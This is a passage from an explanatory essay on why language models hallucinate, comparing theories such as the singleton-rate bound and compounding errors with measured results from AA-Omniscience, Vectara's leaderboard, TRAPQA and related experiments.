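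Models also do worse on harder questions when the text stays the same length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on the easiest questions about texts of 128,000 tokens, but every model's performance collapsed as the questions became harder. The size of a model's window is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with the text inside it.

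### Contradictions in long stories

Models also contradict themselves in texts much shorter than their windows. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduces a test with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and a program that looks for five types of contradiction and cites the conflicting passages. At about 1.33 tokens per word, a 10,000-word story has roughly 13,300 tokens, less than a tenth of a 200,000-token window. When a model with such a window contradicts itself in one of these stories, the earlier passage is still in the window, so the window's limit can't explain the contradiction.

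In *ConWriter*, the number of contradictions per word didn't simply rise with story length, even though the number of pairs of statements that could conflict grows with the square of the length. The paper attributes this to differences between models, tasks and story structures, and to the small sample.

Even if the number of contradictions per word stays the same as stories get longer, long stories can be much more likely to contain at least one. Suppose a model averages one contradiction per 10,000 words, scattered at random. About 37% of its 10,000-word stories would contain none, but only 5% of its 30,000-word stories would. This is the exponential decay in LeCun's formula. If the contradictions were concentrated in a few bad stories, like model A's errors, most long stories could have none. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to report the share of stories without contradictions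 at each length, as well as the average number of contradictions per word.

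## What measured hallucination rates show about the theories

The best-known hallucination rates come from short factual questions. The whole prompt fits in the context window and the answer is usually a name, a date or a number, so there is little chance of an error caused by lost context or by an earlier mistake in the answer. These rates are therefore mainly evidence about the theory that hallucinations come from missing knowledge and guessing.

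### Short factual questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test measures recall, so models answer without a search engine or other tools. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model gets right. The net score is that percentage minus the percentage it gets wrong. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

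That last denominator makes the hallucination rate easy to misread. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right and ten wrong would have a rate of 100%, while one that declined all 100 would have a rate of 0%. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results for September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%.

The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is easier to interpret. It equals the accuracy minus the net score. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so the model got 37% of the questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 55% according to Artificial Analysis in March, but its net score was 33, so it got 22% wrong.

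The table also includes results for two newer models, taken from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of 1 November 2026. This version drops questions that had become too easy, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Some entries are calculated from the published figures, and a row may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
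|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 gave a full answer to 17 more questions in every 100 than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. It got two more right and 15 more wrong. The two models learned different facts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of GPT-5.5's extra answers were poor guesses. A test that counted only right answers would still have ranked GPT-5.5 higher.

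The choice between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.54 points. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the November results, at 4%. But its net score wasn't among the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so it must have answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered about half or more.

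Error rates have fallen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the lowest hallucination rate in November 2025 was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and that the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the 40 models had a net score above zero, and that the best scored 13. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 on the original version. Its accuracy was no higher than 65%, the third-best figure, so it got at most about 22% of the questions wrong. GPT-5.5 had got 37% wrong in April.

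Models that had memorised the public questions would score higher on them than on the private ones. When v1.1 launched in October 2026, the net scores of 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so such memorisation probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Artificial Analysis also counts the test towards its main ranking of models, with separate weights for accuracy and hallucination rate (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). This is close to what Kalai and colleagues proposed, which was that the main tests should penalise wrong answers. But developers changed their models in many other ways over the same months, so the new scoring may not have caused the fall in error rates.

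### Summaries and longer answers

A model can summarize a source inaccurately even when the source is in the prompt. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has tracked how often this happens since 2023, and its original leaderboard covered more than 160 models. Vectara later introduced a harder version, which DEV.co says uses a private set of more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words. The leaderboard reports the hallucination rate separately from the answer rate, so readers can see how often a model refuses.

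Another program, HHEM, classifies each summary as faithful or unfaithful. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* reports that such detectors performed poorly on a set of difficult summaries, written by ten models, in which people had marked the hallucinations. Small differences between models on a leaderboard that uses such a detector may therefore reflect the detector's mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, proposes giving the judging program examples that people have marked.

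The singleton rate can't explain errors in summaries, because the model has the facts in its context window. A hallucination rate for summaries measures how often a model departs from a text it was given, and a model could do well on it while still inventing birthdays when it has no text to consult.

As with contradictions in long stories, the average error rate per claim doesn't show how many long answers contain an error. If 5% of a model's claims are false and each answer has 20 claims, about 64% of its answers contain a false claim when the errors are independent, but only 5% do when the errors are concentrated in answers where every claim is false.

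### Changing the singleton rate on purpose

Kalai and Vempala's theorem is hard to test on deployed models because developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't count the singletons. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) instead trained small models on data whose singleton rate they controlled. The peer-reviewed version, published in February 2026, lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, initials that match Kalai's and Vempala's.

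The first models tested were bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. They were trained on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year in that order. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

This is consistent with the theorem only if the models were badly calibrated at the highest singleton rates. When the singleton rate is 100% and 50% of statements are false, miscalibration must be at least about 0.5, ignoring small correction terms. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate.

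A bigram model can also hallucinate because it predicts each token only from the one before it. It picks the year from the genre alone, so it may give one comedy the release year of another. Data with more singletons usually contain more different films, and so more chances for such mix-ups. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of singletons from the effect of the model's very short window.

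Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again made fewer false statements when the singleton rate was lower. This is better evidence that the theorem applies to language models, although all four are tiny by current standards.

They also tested the theorem's other term, miscalibration, by deliberately making a model miscalibrated. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. The smaller T5 model became overconfident about those people, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40% while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The rate fell because the model generated the repeated biographies more often and so invented new ones less often.

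The same late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repeating examples early in training reduced their hallucinations by 8% to 10%, and repeating them both early and late made little difference in any of the models. These results are consistent with the theorem, under which a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less but won't necessarily do so. Today's chatbots are closer in architecture to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how repetition would affect them.

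Miao and Kearns also considered using the bound as a formula for predicting hallucination rates, but gave up the idea because the coefficients varied too much with the type of model, its size and the data.

In a November 2026 preprint, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues found that singletons have a benefit in larger models. They trained gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, then tested them on materials added to a public database after the training data ended. The higher the singleton rate, the more of these new materials the models identified exactly. A similar experiment on DNA sequences gave the same result.

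On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, gpt-oss-20b proposed more correct formulas as the singleton rate rose, but also more incorrect ones. Both come from the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. If a model's plausible new guesses are true with probability γ, the expected ratio of discoveries to false guesses is

γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.5, the model makes one discovery for every false guess, and at γ = 0.2, one for every four false guesses. Kalai and Vempala's theorem allows almost no discoveries because it assumes that nothing distinguishes one unseen statement from another. But chemistry has patterns that make some unseen formulas more likely than others.

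Uzunoglu and colleagues also checked whether variety in the training data could explain the result. They built data sets of 10,000 examples that always covered exactly 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still increased as they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 40%. This addresses the weakness in the film experiment only for discoveries, because they didn't report hallucinations in this test.

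Repeating the whole training set three or five times removed the relationship between singletons and discoveries. Repetition left the singleton rate of the original data unchanged, but calibration error now rose with the singleton rate, while the number of discoveries stayed roughly flat. This agrees with the paper's version of the theorem, in which calibration error weakens the guarantee.

These experiments support the singleton account less directly than the film facts do. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted a combination of elements, such as hydrogen and oxygen, as a singleton when only one material in the data contained it, whereas Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to counts of individual facts. The result on hallucinations also comes from one model and one field, and the scoring may have counted some workable materials as false because they didn't match the recorded answer.

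### When the right answer had some probability

If hallucination always came from missing knowledge, a model that answers wrongly should give the right answer little or no probability. The preprint *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,000 short questions, always choosing the most probable token. A wrong answer counted as a commitment failure if the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted answer added up to at least 0.2.

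Commitment failures made up 16% of the wrong answers in the smallest models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. This is a weaker result than the paper's subtitle, which says that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer", because more than half of the 70B model's wrong answers were not commitment failures.

In about 80% of the commitment failures, the first token matched the right answer but the continuation didn't. For example, if the right answer is Adam Smith and the model replies "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer, even if the model would always have continued with "Levine". The stricter cases, in which the first token was already wrong, made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers.

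The growing percentage also hides a fall in the other errors. The table compares the smallest and largest Llama models.

| Out of 3,000 questions | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,559 | 1,659 |
| Right answer had a total below 0.2 | 2,158 | 879 |
| First token matched, continuation didn't | 317 | 610 |
| First token wrong, right answer had at least 0.2 | 84 | 170 |

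The larger model assigned almost no probability to the right answer much less often, as one would expect if it had stored more facts. Strict failures doubled, but only from 2.8% to 5.7% of all questions.

A probability of 0.2 is also a low threshold for saying that a model knows an answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives one candidate a probability of 0.55 and another 0.45, and the software always picks the more probable one. On questions like this, it is wrong 45% of the time, and each time the right answer had a probability of 0.45. Yeom and colleagues found that their totals were fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of 2 to 10 percentage points between probability and accuracy in seven of the models. So when the total was 0.2, the model usually had roughly a one-in-five chance of being right. A model that answers anyway is guessing, which Kalai and colleagues say tests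 reward.

Some of the strict failures involve more than uncertainty. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its possible first tokens had a total probability of 0.50. That probability was split among "Saint", "St" and other beginnings, none above 0.25, so the software picked "Mos", the start of a different answer, with 0.31. If it had grouped the spellings first, it would have favoured the right answer.

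Splitting was no longer the main problem in the largest models. When Llama-3.1-70B failed in the strict sense, 99% of the right answer's probability was on a single token, and the wrong token had about 1.45 times as much. The average probability of the wrong token rose with size in models trained to follow instructions, reaching 0.57 in the largest Qwen model, but stayed near 0.3 in models that had only been pretrained. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction training makes models put more probability on the answers they give, both right and wrong.

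### When the model can state the facts separately

The strongest evidence that missing knowledge does not fully explain hallucination comes from TRAPQA, a test introduced in the July 2026 preprint *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026). In its main part, the model reads a short biography that fits two similar scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out, and must choose between them. The prompt might describe a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offer Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as answers. A model that follows the familiar association between relativity and Einstein will wrongly pick Einstein.

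The researchers asked 2,925 such questions with all tools off. They also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the model knew it. In another version of the test, the prompt included full profiles of both scientists.

| Model | Wrong with names only | Wrong with profiles | Share of names-only errors made despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
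| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. It got both of them wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors. (Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may not be a fair comparison.)

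Missing knowledge still made errors much more likely. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong 6.3% of the time when it had learned both facts and 37.2% of the time when it hadn't. Most of its errors were in the first group only because that group contained 87% of the questions. Without the errors in that group, its overall error rate would have fallen from 10.3% to about 4.8%.

A correct reply to a separate question doesn't prove that a model reliably knows a fact, since it may have guessed. The near-perfect scores with profiles show that the models could compare two scientists when given the facts. Without profiles, they often failed to recall the deciding fact and use it while choosing. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, much as working through the steps helped earlier models recognise prime numbers. The extra reasoning helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all.

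In the second part of TRAPQA, the prompt contains everything the model needs to answer. This part was partly inspired by the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions in this style, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. No singleton rate could account for these errors. Because the questions are deliberate traps, the percentages don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

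Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theorem that a misleading association outweighs the correct one if the misleading one is frequent enough in the training data. But the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative probability of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming that the deciding fact doesn't affect the model's answer. Hu and colleagues also don't measure how often the associations appear in the training data.

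In all eight settings of one of its own tests, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which models just prefer famous names and so would make more errors in those cases. They may make fewer errors because they know more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out.

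Many of these errors are also hard to detect from a model's uncertainty. Hu and colleagues tested a method on Llama-3.1-8B that samples several answers and measures how much they disagree in meaning. Given one wrong answer and one right one, it would have picked out the wrong one about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Another method, which had access to the scientists' profiles, would have done so about 99% of the time. Telling a model to decline when it is unsure can't help much with errors that it makes confidently.

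TRAPQA therefore contradicts the claim that missing facts explain all hallucination, but it is consistent with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which covers failures to tell valid statements from invalid ones, whatever their cause.

### The theories against the measurements

The next table matches each account with the closest available evidence, including experiments from earlier sections.

| Account | What it bounds | Nearest measurement | What the data show |
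|---|---|---|---|
| Errors compound from token to token | Chance that a text of a given length has no errors | Running totals, by Sinha and colleagues | Support growth with length in that task; cannot test for a minimum risk at every token |
| Quadratic bound on imitation | Highest possible total cost over T steps | Accuracy after planted mistakes, in the same study | Support the idea that mistakes lead to more; cannot test the bound |
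| Fixed window | What a model can keep of text that has left the window | Questions about a long list after compaction, by Tirmazi and colleagues | Support a loss of detail; say nothing about short questions |
| Global constraints | Computing time on hard problems | Path-finding maps, by Bachmann and Nagarajan | Support a failure to learn to plan; cannot test the hardness theorems |
| Computability | Whether some question defeats the model | Any benchmark | Cannot test it |
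| Singleton rate | Lowest error rate of a calibrated model | Film facts and biographies, by Miao and Kearns | Support the direction in small models; cannot test it in deployed ones |
| Missing facts explain every error | Nothing, since it isn't a theorem | TRAPQA, by Hu and colleagues | Contradict it |
| Tests reward guessing | Expected score for guessing or declining | AA-Omniscience | Support the effect on rankings; cannot show why developers' models guess |
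| Limited storage | Memory needed per fact | Transformers trained on random strings, by Guo and Li | Support it in that setting; cannot show its share of ordinary errors |
| Generation in the limit | Whether a learner's errors ever stop | None | Cannot test it |

Benchmarks can't test several of the theories because these concern the worst case, while a benchmark measures an average over the questions its designers chose. A program that stored the answers to every question in AA-Omniscience would score 100%, yet the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues would apply to it as much as to any other program. Because the theorem doesn't determine whether a model's failures will appear in a test, it is equally compatible with error rates of 0%, 5% and 37%.

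No run of good results can refute a worst-case theorem, which is true if a model fails on even one question. That question may be outside the test or of a kind that nobody ever asks. If a model answered 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate on questions of that kind was below about 0.1%. High error rates don't confirm such a theorem either. The rate fell from 37% for GPT-5.5 to at most 22% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, within months, although the theorem applies to both models because both are computable.

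The singleton theorem is about averages, so it could in principle predict a hallucination rate, but only if both the singleton rate and the miscalibration were known. Declining to answer makes a model miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, so the theorem allows error rates to fall as models learn to say "I don't know". Gemini 4 Carbon apparently does this for many of the questions it can't answer.

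Measurements can set an upper limit on the per-token risk of error in LeCun's formula, but they can't show that the risk is zero. If a model wrote 1,000-token answers and 95% of them were entirely correct, any minimum risk shared by every token could be at most about 0.005%, though the data would also be compatible with a smaller minimum.
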